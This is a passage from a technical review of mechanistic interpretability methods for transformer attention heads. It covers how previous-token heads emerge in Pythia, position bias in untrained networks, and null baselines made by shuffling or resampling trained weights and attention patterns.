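*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) followed the same behaviour in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine runs of each size from different random seeds. Trott scored every head on sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and kept the highest score in each model. That score began to climb at around step 1,000, or between steps 512 and 2,000 on a curve fitted to all the runs. Runs of the same size followed nearly identical curves, with an average correlation of 0.99, and runs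 of different sizes still correlated at 0.95.

Larger models started slightly earlier. This fits Li's results, because Li's two models are the two largest of Trott's four sizes and were well under way by step 512. Larger models also reached higher peaks, which may be partly because they have more heads. The best of 384 heads in Pythia-410M will tend to score higher than the best of 24 in Pythia-14M, even if the heads are no better on average.

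Trott plots the step-0 scores but doesn't list them. They should be about ten times Li's 0.01, because Trott's inputs are single sentences. On a 25-token sentence, a head with flat attention averages 0.12, and the highest-scoring head in a model should be slightly above that.

The timing is regular, but the location of these heads varies. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. This raises the question of whether the starting weights already predict which head will become the strongest.

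Li looked for such a mark by tracing each model's eventual main previous-token head back through earlier checkpoints. One measure was the share of a head's rotary weights that treats forward and backward distances differently, which is 0.5 for random weights. At step 512, when previous-token behaviour had already reached 0.37, the eventual main head ranked in the bottom 4 percent of heads on this measure. By step 1,000 it ranked in the top 10 percent. Pythia has no public checkpoint between those two steps, so the data can't show whether the weights or the behaviour changed first.

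This negative result comes from one head in each of two models and a few properties of $M$. The starting weights could still favour a particular head in some other way, for example if that head happens to attend slightly more to the previous token. Correlating each head's step-0 score with its final score across Trott's 36 runs would test that directly.

After the first four billion tokens, the median rotational share fell from 0.61 to about 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other, while the previous-token heads kept high values. A high rotational share therefore points to previous-token heads in a fully trained Pythia, but every head in an untrained Pythia has a high share. A cut-off of 0.55, chosen from the trained model, would label nearly all the untrained model's heads as previous-token heads, though none behaves like one. Random weights already give a high share, and training changed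 it less in the previous-token heads than in the others.

Random attention weights can be useful even when the heads score at chance. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas froze the attention and feed-forward weights at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. These networks could do modular arithmetic, add decimal numbers, check whether parentheses balance and recall items from earlier in the input. With training, the embeddings came to encode tokens in ways the random weights could already process usefully. A control without learned structure therefore needs untrained embeddings as well as untrained heads.

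### How position affects influence through the whole network

Stacked layers can produce a strong position bias even when no head has a positional preference. The U-shaped influence curve that Chowdhury derived is easiest to follow with four tokens. If attention is perfectly flat, the attention shares form an averaging matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

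Each row shows where one token reads from. After one layer, the last token has taken a quarter of its content from each position. In the second layer it again reads equally from all four positions, but those positions now hold mixtures. Position 1 still holds only the first token, while position 2 holds half of the first token, position 3 a third of it and position 4 a quarter. The first token's share of the result is

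$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.52,$$

and the last token's share is only 1/16. These shares are the bottom row of $A^2$.

With residual connections, attention supplies only a fraction $\alpha$ of each new vector, and the matrix for one layer becomes $(1-\alpha)I+\alpha A$. The table shows each token's influence on the last position, with $\alpha = 1/2$ in the bottom row.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
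|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The bottom row is U-shaped.

The size of $\alpha$ matters a lot in deep networks. With 24 layers, the residual connections alone keep 8 percent of the last token's vector if $\alpha$ is 0.1, but less than a ten-millionth if $\alpha$ is 0.5. For 2,048 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the model predicts an influence of roughly 0.02 for the first token, 0.0002 for a token in the middle and 0.08 for the last token.

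To test the theory, Chowdhury gave a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B network random weights and measured how much the output at the last of 2,048 tokens changed when each input embedding changed slightly. The measured curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one. Removing RoPE barely changed the curve, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the two versions. Untrained GPT-2 small and medium, which use learned absolute position embeddings, also produced U-shaped curves.

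Rank correlation is a weak test here because it depends only on the order of the positions. Any curve that fell steadily until the last token would score close to 1. Chowdhury also reports a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 between prediction and measurement, which is better evidence because it measures how far influence would have to move along the input to turn one curve into the other.

The RoPE comparison measures the combined effect of 24 layers with 14 heads each, so it doesn't show that every rotary head has flat attention. Single heads' chance preferences for certain distances should largely cancel in the combined effect. Flat attention is also a safer assumption at this model's width of 896 than at 4,096.

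### Whether training keeps the U shape

Chowdhury then measured the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B on 200 texts and also found a U shape. The ratio of highest to lowest influence was about 100 before training and about 1,000 afterwards. Training also added sharp local spikes. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without a separator, the pretrained model showed spikes at the joins and the untrained one did not. In a separate run of 100 training steps, spikes appeared within about 50 steps, and the influence of middle positions fell further relative to that of the last token. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary pretraining does not overcome a bias that the architecture creates.

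The measurements support a weaker claim, because a U shape before training and another one after it could have different causes, and the right arms of the two differ in width. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) studies a continuous version of the same averaging model. It proves that with flat attention, if the input has more tokens than the network has layers, influence falls from each token to the next up to the next-to-last one, and only the final token has more influence than the token before it. The right arm of the U is therefore one token wide. In the pretrained Qwen2, Chowdhury found high influence across the last 10 to 15 percent of the tokens. The averaging model doesn't produce that broad arm, so training must have added it.

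Training data can also matter. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight. When the answer in the training data was always first or last, with equal probability, two-layer networks with position encodings did worst on answers in the middle. Training with the answer at random positions did not produce this dip, although deeper networks still favoured early positions. The models are tiny, and the study measured retrieval accuracy rather than the gradient that Chowdhury measured. Still, the result is evidence against treating poor use of the middle as fixed before training.

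An untrained network can therefore depend strongly on the first and last tokens even if it has no positional heads. The baseline for a trained model's reliance on its first token should be the influence curve of an untrained network, not the $1/i$ null for one head.

### A direction that every token shares

Chowdhury's model leaves out the feed-forward blocks because they move no information between positions. However, they affect rotary heads indirectly. They raise $c$, the fraction of each token vector's squared length that lies along a shared direction, and a higher $c$ strengthens the preference for certain distances that a head has by chance.

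Li, Tong and colleagues (2026; not the Li of the checkpoint study) measured $c$ in *Transformers Are Born Biased*. They fed 2,000 random inputs to an untrained 12-layer GPT-2 with rotary embeddings and compared the final vectors of the last token across inputs. The average cosine similarity would be near zero for unrelated vectors and is $c$ for vectors that share only one direction.

| Untrained network | Average cosine similarity |
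|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 0.0001 |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.46 |

The feed-forward blocks start the effect, as expected when the activation function's average output is above zero. With tanh, which is symmetric around zero, the similarity stays at zero. A single ReLU block without normalisation or residual connections gives an expected similarity of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32.

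Attention then amplifies it. Averaging over $T$ tokens leaves the shared part of the vectors intact and divides the squared size of the individual parts by $T$. Starting from a shared fraction of $1/\pi$, the fraction after averaging is

$$\frac{1/\pi}{1/\pi+(1-1/\pi)/T}=\frac{T}{T+\pi-1},$$

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Li and colleagues measured the same value. The full network reaches only 0.46 because its residual connections preserve the differences between tokens.

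With $c = 0.46$, width 768 and weights at the 0.02 scale, the earlier formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 for the difference in logit between the previous token and the one 65 places back. A head one standard deviation above the mean would give the previous token 1.16 times as much attention as the more distant one. At this width, the shared direction should barely change the previous-token null, even in the last layers, where it is strongest.

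The shared direction depends on the random seed, and it biases an untrained network toward certain output tokens. In the rotary GPT-2 models, the most frequent top token ranked first on 2.6 to 10.2 percent of random inputs, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Li and colleagues describe this bias as robust across architectures, but in their small LLaMA-2 model the most frequent top token ranked first on only 0.06 to 0.09 percent of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone would produce a figure of about 0.04 percent. LLaMA's feed-forward blocks multiply the activation by a second random projection that is as often negative as positive, which probably removes most of the shared vector. The value of 0.46 should therefore not be applied to LLaMA-style models.

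Li and colleagues also claim that the bias persists through training. To test this, they trained a network for one pass through a web-text dataset and compared its outputs on random inputs with those of its untrained version, using only the 50 output dimensions with the strongest initial bias. The correlations were small but consistently higher than those between the same untrained network and models trained from another seed, though the two sets overlapped.

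A statistical test based on this difference matched four trained models to their own initialisations, with p-values between 0.003 and about $10^{-10}$, and gave no match when the seeds differed. This is good evidence that a trace of the starting weights survives training, but much weaker evidence for a lasting preference large enough to matter in practice. The experiment did not score attention heads, whose behaviour changed quickly in Li's Pythia checkpoints.

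### Architectures that favour recent tokens from the start

Some architectures make individual heads favour nearby tokens before any learning. ALiBi's distance penalty is the clearest case. On a long input, an untrained head with a slope of 1/2 has an average attention distance of about 1.5 tokens if its content scores are close to zero. A head that attends equally to all tokens would average about 500 tokens at the end of a 1,024-token input.

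With ALiBi, an untrained control has to match heads by slope. A trained head with a slope of 1/2 and a previous-token score of 0.24 can be called positional, but it scores no higher than an untrained head with the same slope. A score of 0.6 would be evidence of learning. So would a score of 0.02, because the head must have learned content scores strong enough to overcome its built-in preference for nearby tokens. A test that looks only for unusually high scores would miss this second case.

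Stacking layers weakens this recency. In an attention-only network, each ALiBi layer moves the source of information back by a random number of steps, and the steps add up. For a network of $t+1$ layers with the same slope $m$, Wu and colleagues showed that the influence of a token $x$ places back is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx},$$

which peaks near $x = t/(e^m-1)$. With a slope of 1/2 and 24 layers, the peak lies about 35 tokens back, although every single layer attends most to the current token. Residual connections shorten the drift considerably. If attention supplies a tenth of each new vector, information makes 2.4 attention steps on average over the 24 layers and moves back by fewer than four tokens.

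Herasimchyk and colleagues tested how far these built-in preferences account for trained models. For five ALiBi models from the BLOOM, MPT and Falcon families, they set all content scores to zero, leaving only the causal mask and the slopes. They combined the resulting attention with an estimate of how much each layer's attention contributes relative to its residual connection, then compared the predicted influence curve with the one measured on 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens. The Wasserstein distance between the two curves, as a fraction of the input length, ranged from 0.02 for MPT-30B to 0.15 for MPT-7B. Without residual connections, the distance was 0.61 to 0.66, because the calculation put nearly all the influence on the first token.

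The fit is surprisingly good for a calculation that ignores everything the heads have learned about content. But the calculation is only partly an untrained baseline, because its residual estimates come from the trained models. Chowdhury also objected to an earlier version of the work that measurements from a trained network cannot separate architecture from learning. Repeating the calculation with residual estimates from an untrained BLOOM would show how much of the fit depends on training.

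Local attention windows raise the previous-token scores of untrained heads. In every second layer of GPT-Neo, each token attends only to the most recent 256 tokens. An untrained head in such a layer spreads its attention evenly over the window, so its expected previous-token score on a 1,024-token input is 0.0079, compared with 0.0064 without the window. With a 16-token window, the expected score would be 0.064, ten times the value for full attention. A score that measured the share of attention within the last 256 tokens would be exactly 1 for every GPT-Neo head with a local window, trained or untrained.

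A window can also force a score to zero. In the induction test, an induction head attends to the token $N-1$ places back, where $N$ is the length of the repeated sequence. If $N$ is larger than the window, the head cannot attend to that token, so its induction score is zero whatever its weights are. The trained and untrained scores are then equal, and comparing them can show an effect of training only if the repeated sequence is made shorter.

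## Measurements on shuffled and resampled trained weights

A trained network differs from its untrained version in both the size and the arrangement of its weights. To separate the effects of size and arrangement, researchers start from the trained weights and randomise only part of what training produced. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that preserve the least. The rows of $W_q$ are the head's internal dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small), and its columns are the coordinates of the token vector (768).

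| Randomisation | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian draws with matched mean and spread | Average and standard deviation of the weights | Individual weights, singular values, directions |
| Shuffling single entries | Every individual weight, including extreme ones | Which weights share a row or column, singular values, directions |
| Permuting the rows of $W_q$ only | Singular values of $W_q$ and $W_k$; the token directions the head can respond to | The match between query and key dimensions; singular values of $M$ |
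| Spectrum-matched null | Singular values of $M$ | All directions of $M$ |
| Permuting the columns of $W_q$ only | Singular values and entries of $M$ | The match between the token coordinates that queries and keys use |
| Scrambling within fixed subspaces | Singular values; the subspaces on both sides of the operator | Which direction on one side connects to which on the other |
| Permuting the rotary pairing | All of $M$; which coordinates rotate | Which coordinates rotate together, and how fast |

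The nulls in the middle of the order can't be strictly ranked, because permuting the rows of $W_q$ preserves the subspaces of $M$ and changes its singular values, while the spectrum-matched null does the reverse.

### A permutation that changes nothing

Permuting the internal dimensions of queries and keys together looks like a shuffle, but it has no effect on $M$. Take a head with two internal dimensions and token vectors of length two:

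$$W_q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad W_k=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad M=W_q^{\top}W_k=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the rows of both matrices gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&6\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the same $M$. Each entry of $M$ is a sum with one term per internal dimension, and the order of the terms makes no difference. In GPT-2, the head's attention on every text also stays the same. A researcher who shuffles the rows of $W_q$ and $W_k$ with the same random seed will make this mistake, and every draw from the supposed null will equal the trained score.

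Swapping the rows of $W_q$ alone does change the head:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\9&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The directional fraction rises from 0.10 to 0.51, and the size of $M$ from 6.8 to 9.7. Swapping the columns of $W_q$ instead exchanges the rows of $M$, which leaves its size and singular values the same but raises the directional fraction to 0.31.

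### Gaussian draws with the trained mean and spread

Elhelo and Geva used the loosest of these methods to check MAPS, which scores a head for relations such as "country to capital" from its value and output weights. They were concerned that a head might pass the 15 percent cut-off only because related words have similar embeddings. For each layer, they drew as many random matrices as the layer has heads, using the layer's mean and standard deviation. They kept the trained embeddings and ran the same relation tests.

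No random matrix qualified in Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B or 12B, or Llama-3.1 8B or 70B. In GPT-2 XL, the sixth model, 5 random matrices qualified, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. Similar embeddings alone therefore explain few of the labels.

Five is still far more than independent guesses would produce. GPT-2's list for "country to capital" has 43 pairs, and a head needs 7 correct capitals to pass. If each top-ten list were chosen at random from about 50,000 tokens, the chance of 7 correct would be less than one in $10^{17}$. But the guesses are not independent, because a random matrix sends similar inputs to similar outputs. If it happens to send one country towards the region of the embedding space that holds capital cities, it will send most other countries there too.

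This also exposes a weakness in the labels of trained heads. A head that promoted the same ten capitals after every country would score 10 out of 43, or 23 percent, and pass without linking any country to its own capital. Rescoring each head with the capitals randomly reassigned would reveal such heads, because their scores would hardly change.

In the Gaussian control, matching the standard deviation does not affect the result, because multiplying a matrix by a positive number does not change which ten tokens rank highest. The random matrices also have the shape of the full value-output product, 1,600 by 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, and use all 1,600 independent directions, whereas a trained head can use at most 64. The test therefore doesn't show how many labels random matrices of realistic rank would receive. Drawing the value and output weights separately and multiplying them would show this.

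Matching the spread matters more when a measure depends on the size of a network's internal vectors. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of random network in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They studied sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often judge the features by asking a language model to describe each one, then testing whether the description predicts which tokens activate it.

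Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model
- Gaussian weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix, including the embeddings
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the public step-0 checkpoint
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

In Pythia-6.9B, description scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the noise inputs were close to chance. The overlap was smaller in the smallest models. On several other measures, the Gaussian networks with matched variance resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 network did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights. With only a step-0 baseline, researchers would have credited training with differences that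 come from weight size.

The networks did differ on one measure, the range of tokens each feature responded to. In the trained model, this range was wider in later layers, while features in the randomised models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Autoencoders need training, so these results don't apply directly to training-free head scores. They do show how random weights can score well on a plausible measure of interpretability, and why it helps to have several baselines.

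### Shuffled entries and the Marchenko–Pastur law

Shuffling the entries of a matrix keeps every weight but breaks up the patterns that the weights form together. Random matrix theory predicts the outcome. If a large $n \times m$ matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, nearly all its singular values lie between

$$\sigma(\sqrt n-\sqrt m)\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma(\sqrt n+\sqrt m),$$

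and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution. For the query weights of one head in GPT-2 small, with $\sigma = 0.02$, the range is 0.39 to 0.71.

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) compared this law with the weight spectra of trained image classifiers. In LeNet5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, the law fitted most of the spectrum of one large layer, but a few values were well above its range. In the much larger AlexNet, no version of the law fitted well, because the spectrum had a long tail with no clear edge.

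A heavy tail in a weight matrix's spectrum could come from patterns among the weights or from a few very large weights. Shuffling the weights distinguishes the two causes because it destroys the patterns but keeps the large weights. In one layer of the image classifier VGG16, *SETOL* (2025) reports a heavy-tailed spectrum for the trained matrix and a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum after shuffling, so the tail came from how the weights were arranged.

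Outlier eigenvalues sometimes remain after a layer's weights are shuffled. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) tests for them by shuffling the layer's entries, fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law to the shuffled spectrum, and counting the eigenvalues beyond its upper edge plus a margin for random fluctuation. The paper calls these eigenvalues correlation traps. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) points out that shuffling keeps only the magnitudes of the weights, so a trap must come from unusually large individual weights. In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026), the number of traps rises as test accuracy falls during very long training.

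According to Martin and Mahoney, a single strong component stands out from a random matrix only if its size exceeds $\sigma(nm)^{1/4}$. For one head's query weights in GPT-2 small, a single weight would have to be about 15 standard deviations from zero to meet this condition. Gaussian draws practically never contain such a weight, but an entry shuffle keeps any that training produced. For a head without extreme weights, shuffling and Gaussian sampling should give nearly the same null.

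Language models also depart from the law. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, which stayed closer to the random spectrum. The outlying directions also lined up with eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which are uncorrelated directions of variation in those inputs. In one middle layer of Pythia, this alignment was already present after 1,000 training steps. Li found strong previous-token behaviour by the same point in training in a model of the same size.

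This is good evidence that training shapes the query weights, but weak evidence about individual heads, because Staats and colleagues analysed each layer's full query matrix, which stacks the weights of all its heads. The singular values of $W_q$ also depend on a head's arbitrary internal coordinates, unlike those of $M$.

The Marchenko–Pastur law is too narrow for $M$, however, because $M$ is a product of two random matrices. For a head of GPT-2 small, the law for a single 64-by-768 matrix limits the largest squared singular value to 1.66 times the average, while the limit for the product is 2.04 times. A researcher who used the single-matrix limit would find outliers in heads with random weights.

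The unfinished blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* avoids this error by simulating the product. It measures how evenly a head's strength is spread over its directions with the normalised participation ratio,

$$\text{NPR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{d_k\sum_k\lambda_k^2},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a squared singular value of $M$ and $d_k$ is the head size. The ratio is 1 when all directions are equally strong and $1/d_k$ when there is only one. For random weights it should be close to $1/(1+2d_k/d)$, or 0.86 in GPT-2 small. The post finds that most GPT-2 heads are near the random value, with clear exceptions in the earliest layers, and that larger models have lower ratios.

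A control for this ratio has to shuffle the entries of $W_q$ and $W_k$ before multiplying them. Shuffling the entries of $M$ would be a poor control because $M$ has at most 64 nonzero singular values in GPT-2 small, while a shuffled version has 768.

### Random directions with the trained singular values

A GPT-2 head's singular values can be nearly random even when its directions are far from random. Li's spectrum-matched null tests the directions alone. Any $M$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, $U$ holds the query-side directions, and $V$ holds the key-side directions. The null keeps $\Sigma$ and replaces $U$ and $V$ with random perpendicular directions.

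In GPT-2 small, Li found that 141 of the 144 heads lay more than two standard deviations from this null on the directional fraction or the rotational share, compared with about 7 to 13 expected by chance. The departures were also related to what the heads do, as the directional fraction had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the previous-token score and −0.50 with the induction score. Li had predicted that induction heads would be strongly directional, and reports that the prediction failed.

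The pattern across models is harder to detect with a null. For each of seven models, Li checked how the rotational shares of the five heads with the highest previous-token scores ranked among those of all the model's heads.

| Model | Positional scheme | Median rank of the five heads (0 = lowest share, 1 = highest) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 0.23 |
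| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary, 25% of coordinates | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Rotary, 25% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary, 100% | 0.79 |

All three rotary models rank above all four others. If the seven ranks were assigned at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 35, which gives Li's p-value of 0.029, the smallest that seven models can produce. The split fits how each scheme encodes position. With learned position vectors, a head can match neighbouring positions much as it would match similar words, while a rotary head has to use rotations.

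A head can rank high within its model without scoring above the null. In the rotary models, the strongest previous-token heads have a rotational share of about 0.61, the value for random weights, and most other heads have fallen below it. In Pythia-410M, the z-scores of the previous-token heads ranged from −0.1 to 5.0, while the median for all heads was −11. In Pythia-1.4B, the median z-score was −3.7 for the previous-token heads and −13.9 for all heads.

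A rule that labels heads whose rotational share exceeds the null would therefore miss some previous-token heads in Pythia-410M and most of them in Pythia-1.4B. A rule that labels any head far from the null would do worse, because it would also select the large majority of heads, whose rotations have shrunk. Training mostly reduced the structure this score measures, although the usual reasoning assumes that training adds it. Finding previous-token heads therefore requires comparing them with other trained heads as well as with the null.

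Even then, the rotational share is only a rough guide. A rank of 0.89 in Pythia-410M means that about 42 of the model's 384 heads have a higher share, and most of those can't be among the five strongest previous-token heads.

The null matters less when the aim is only to rank heads within one model. Li measured the partial correlation between the rotational share and the previous-token score in GPT-2, controlling for the directional fraction. It was −0.206 with raw values and −0.204 with values measured relative to the null.

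### Keeping the subspaces as well

In a trained head, the token directions that affect the queries may overlap with those that affect the keys. The spectrum-matched null uses random directions, which removes most of this overlap, leaving about 64/768, or 8 percent, in GPT-2 small. It also randomises how the head connects directions within the two subspaces. A head may therefore differ from the null because of the overlap, the connections, or both.

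Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, separated these effects for the copying half of a head, the product of its output and value weights. (This Li is neither of the two mentioned so far.) Calling this operator $T$, they measured how closely applying it twice resembles applying it once and rescaling:

$$\mathcal P(T)=\frac{\langle T^2,T\rangle^2}{\|T^2\|^2\,\|T\|^2},$$

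where $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. They call this closure. It is 1 for an operator that copies a set of directions unchanged and discards the rest, and also for one that reverses their sign.

Their first control paired each head's output weights with the value weights of another head in the same layer. This preserves each trained matrix exactly and breaks only the pairing. In six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters, between 4 and 8 percent of real heads had closure of at least 0.9, and no mismatched pair reached 0.75. Median closure was 0.27 to 0.53 for the real heads and about 0.0001 for the mismatched pairs. The mismatched median is close to the expected squared cosine of two random operators on 128 dimensions, which is $1/128^2$, or about 0.00006.

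The second, stricter control kept the singular values of $T$, the subspaces it reads from and writes to, and all the angles between those subspaces. It changed only the connections between reading and writing directions. Over 7,304 heads in nine models, median closure fell from 0.336 to 0.0001, and 98.6 percent of heads had higher closure in their trained form. None of the 58,432 scrambled versions reached 0.85. The highest closure among them came from a head with almost all its strength in one direction, where closure is nearly automatic.

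Feng and Li also searched for connections that would give high closure under the same constraints. They found closure above 0.8 in every layer they examined, including layers where no trained head reached 0.9. The subspaces and singular values therefore allow high closure almost everywhere, but random connections practically never produce it. This is strong evidence that training creates the structure. It doesn't show that the model uses the structure, because closure describes applying an operator twice, while a head applies it once.

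The same scramble would be a useful check on Li's results for $M$. If a fraction $G$ of the query and key subspaces overlaps and the connections within them are random, the standard deviation of the directional fraction is roughly $G/(2d_k)$. With $G = 64/768$, this equals $1/(2d)$, the width of the spectrum-matched null. If the subspaces coincide, the standard deviation is 0.0078, twelve times as large, and the centre shifts slightly, from 0.707 to 0.702. A head with a directional fraction of 0.700 would then be ten standard deviations from the spectrum-matched null but well within the spread for random connections. Some of Li's 141 heads may differ from the null only because their queries and keys respond to the same token directions. That would still be an effect of training, but a less specific one than learning to attend backwards or forwards.

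### Shuffling only the rotary pairing

Permuting the query and key coordinates together has no effect in GPT-2, but it changes a rotary head because it changes which coordinates are paired and how fast they rotate. $M$, which gives the scores at distance zero, stays the same.

Li used this shuffle to investigate why the rotational share predicts previous-token behaviour in rotary models. In Pythia-410M, its partial correlation with the previous-token score was 0.35 after controlling for the directional fraction. Also controlling for two summaries of how the head uses its rotary coordinates reduced this to 0.14 (61 percent lower). In Pythia-1.4B, the same added controls reduced it from 0.50 to 0.31 (38 percent lower). These drops suggest that the rotational share predicts the behaviour partly because it reflects the use of rotary embeddings.

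If the exact pairing matters, summaries computed with the wrong pairing should explain less. They did in Pythia-410M, but randomly shuffled pairings still reduced the partial correlation by 31 to 38 percent on average across the two models. The shuffle keeps the rotating quarter of the coordinates separate from the rest, so much of the effect depends only on which coordinates rotate.

The p-value for the additional effect of the true pairing was 0.039 in Pythia-410M and 0.12 in Pythia-1.4B. The 0.039 comes from 50 shuffles and matches $(1+1)/(50+1)$, so one shuffle did at least as well as the true pairing. Li calls this evidence marginal. Both p-values concern a correlation across all the heads of a model, so they do not show whether any particular head is positional.

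Another check supports the broader link with rotary embeddings. Li made up rotary pairs for the three models that use learned absolute positions and so have no real ones. Summaries of these pairs did not predict previous-token scores, and adding them reduced the partial correlation by only 4 to 22 percent.

The pairing shuffle would also suit positional capacity, $\rho$. It keeps the denominator of $\rho$, the squared size of $M$, and changes the numerator. If induction heads have low capacity because their weight lies in slowly rotating pairs, shuffling the pairs should raise $\rho$.

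### Scores that a shuffle cannot test

A shuffle can test a score only if it is able to change that score. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, state this precisely for column permutations. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, then $PP^{\top}$ is the identity, so

$$(WP)(WP)^{\top}=WPP^{\top}W^{\top}=WW^{\top}.$$

The permuted matrix therefore has the same singular values, overall size, row sizes and set of entries as the original. Any statistic that depends only on these is unchanged, even if the network now computes something different.

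Kumar and Najan tested whether language models that predict a small network's output from its weights work through the computation or rely on summary statistics. They permuted the columns of the network's last layer, which changes its output but preserves those statistics. On 24 networks built for the test, a scripted reader that relied on the preserved information kept giving its old answers. The language model Qwen3.8-27B gave the permuted network's answer on 91 percent of the inputs where the answer had changed, and the original network's answer on 1 percent.

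Their experiments used small classifiers, but the algebra applies to attention heads. The spectrum-matched null amounts to multiplying $W_q$ and $W_k$ by random rotations $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ on the side that meets the token vector. Positional capacity compares the sizes of two operators, and rotating both leaves their sizes alone:

$$\|Q_1^{\top}W_q^{\top}[R(\Delta)-I]W_kQ_2\|=\|W_q^{\top}[R(\Delta)-I]W_k\|.$$

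So $\rho$ has exactly the same value in every draw, and the spectrum-matched null can't test it. The next table applies the same reasoning to the other scores in a rotary model.

| Score | Shuffling entries of $W_q$ and $W_k$ | Spectrum-matched null, or permuting columns of $W_q$ | Permuting the rotary pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of $M$'s singular values | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged |
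| Directional fraction | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| Rotational share | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| Positional capacity | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| Previous-token and induction scores | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The first row applies to *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026), which sorts heads by how concentrated the spectrum of $M$ is, without running the model on any text. It associates concentrated spectra with retrieval heads, which search the whole text for relevant content, and diffuse spectra with heads that attend mainly to the first and most recent tokens. Against a spectrum-matched null, every draw would equal the trained value, so all 999 draws would count as at least as extreme and the p-value would be exactly 1 for every head, whether or not the score is meaningful. An entry shuffle of $W_q$ and $W_k$ could test whether training concentrated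 the spectrum, but not whether heads with concentrated spectra retrieve anything.

A shuffle that changes a score can still be uninformative. Kumar and Najan tested 60 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Across these networks, accuracy after their chosen permutation correlated at 0.975 with accuracy after swapping two random columns, so it reflected general damage more than the particular rewiring. The changes in predictions on individual images were more specific to the permutation, since a typical random swap reproduced only 14 percent of them. A previous-token score that collapses after a head's weights are shuffled could likewise reflect general damage. A tighter randomisation, such as the rotary-pairing shuffle, would help narrow down which part of the head's structure the score depends on.

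## Baselines that randomise attention patterns instead of weights

Shuffling a head's weights changes both where the head attends and how sharply, so either change could explain a drop in its score. For scores that measure attention, researchers can instead keep the trained weights, run the model as usual, and randomly reassign each token's attention shares among the tokens it could have attended to. This randomises where the head attends without changing how sharply, so it is a better test of whether the head picks out particular tokens or merely concentrates its attention somewhere.

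### Sharp attention in protein models

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, used this method on transformers trained on protein sequences, where each token is an amino acid. When a protein folds, amino acids that are far apart in the sequence can come into contact. To find heads that attend to such contacts, they computed what proportion of each head's attention shares above 0.3 linked two amino acids in contact. In the best head of their main model, TapeBert, the proportion was 44.7 percent, although contacts make up only 1.3 percent of all pairs.

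They first tried two other controls, a network with random weights and a network trained on shuffled sequences. Neither produced any attention above 0.3, so there was nothing to score. This is expected for the random weights, because untrained logits at TapeBert's width of 768 have a standard deviation of only 0.31. In a protein of 100 amino acids, an attention of 0.3 requires a logit about 3.8 above average, which is 12 standard deviations.

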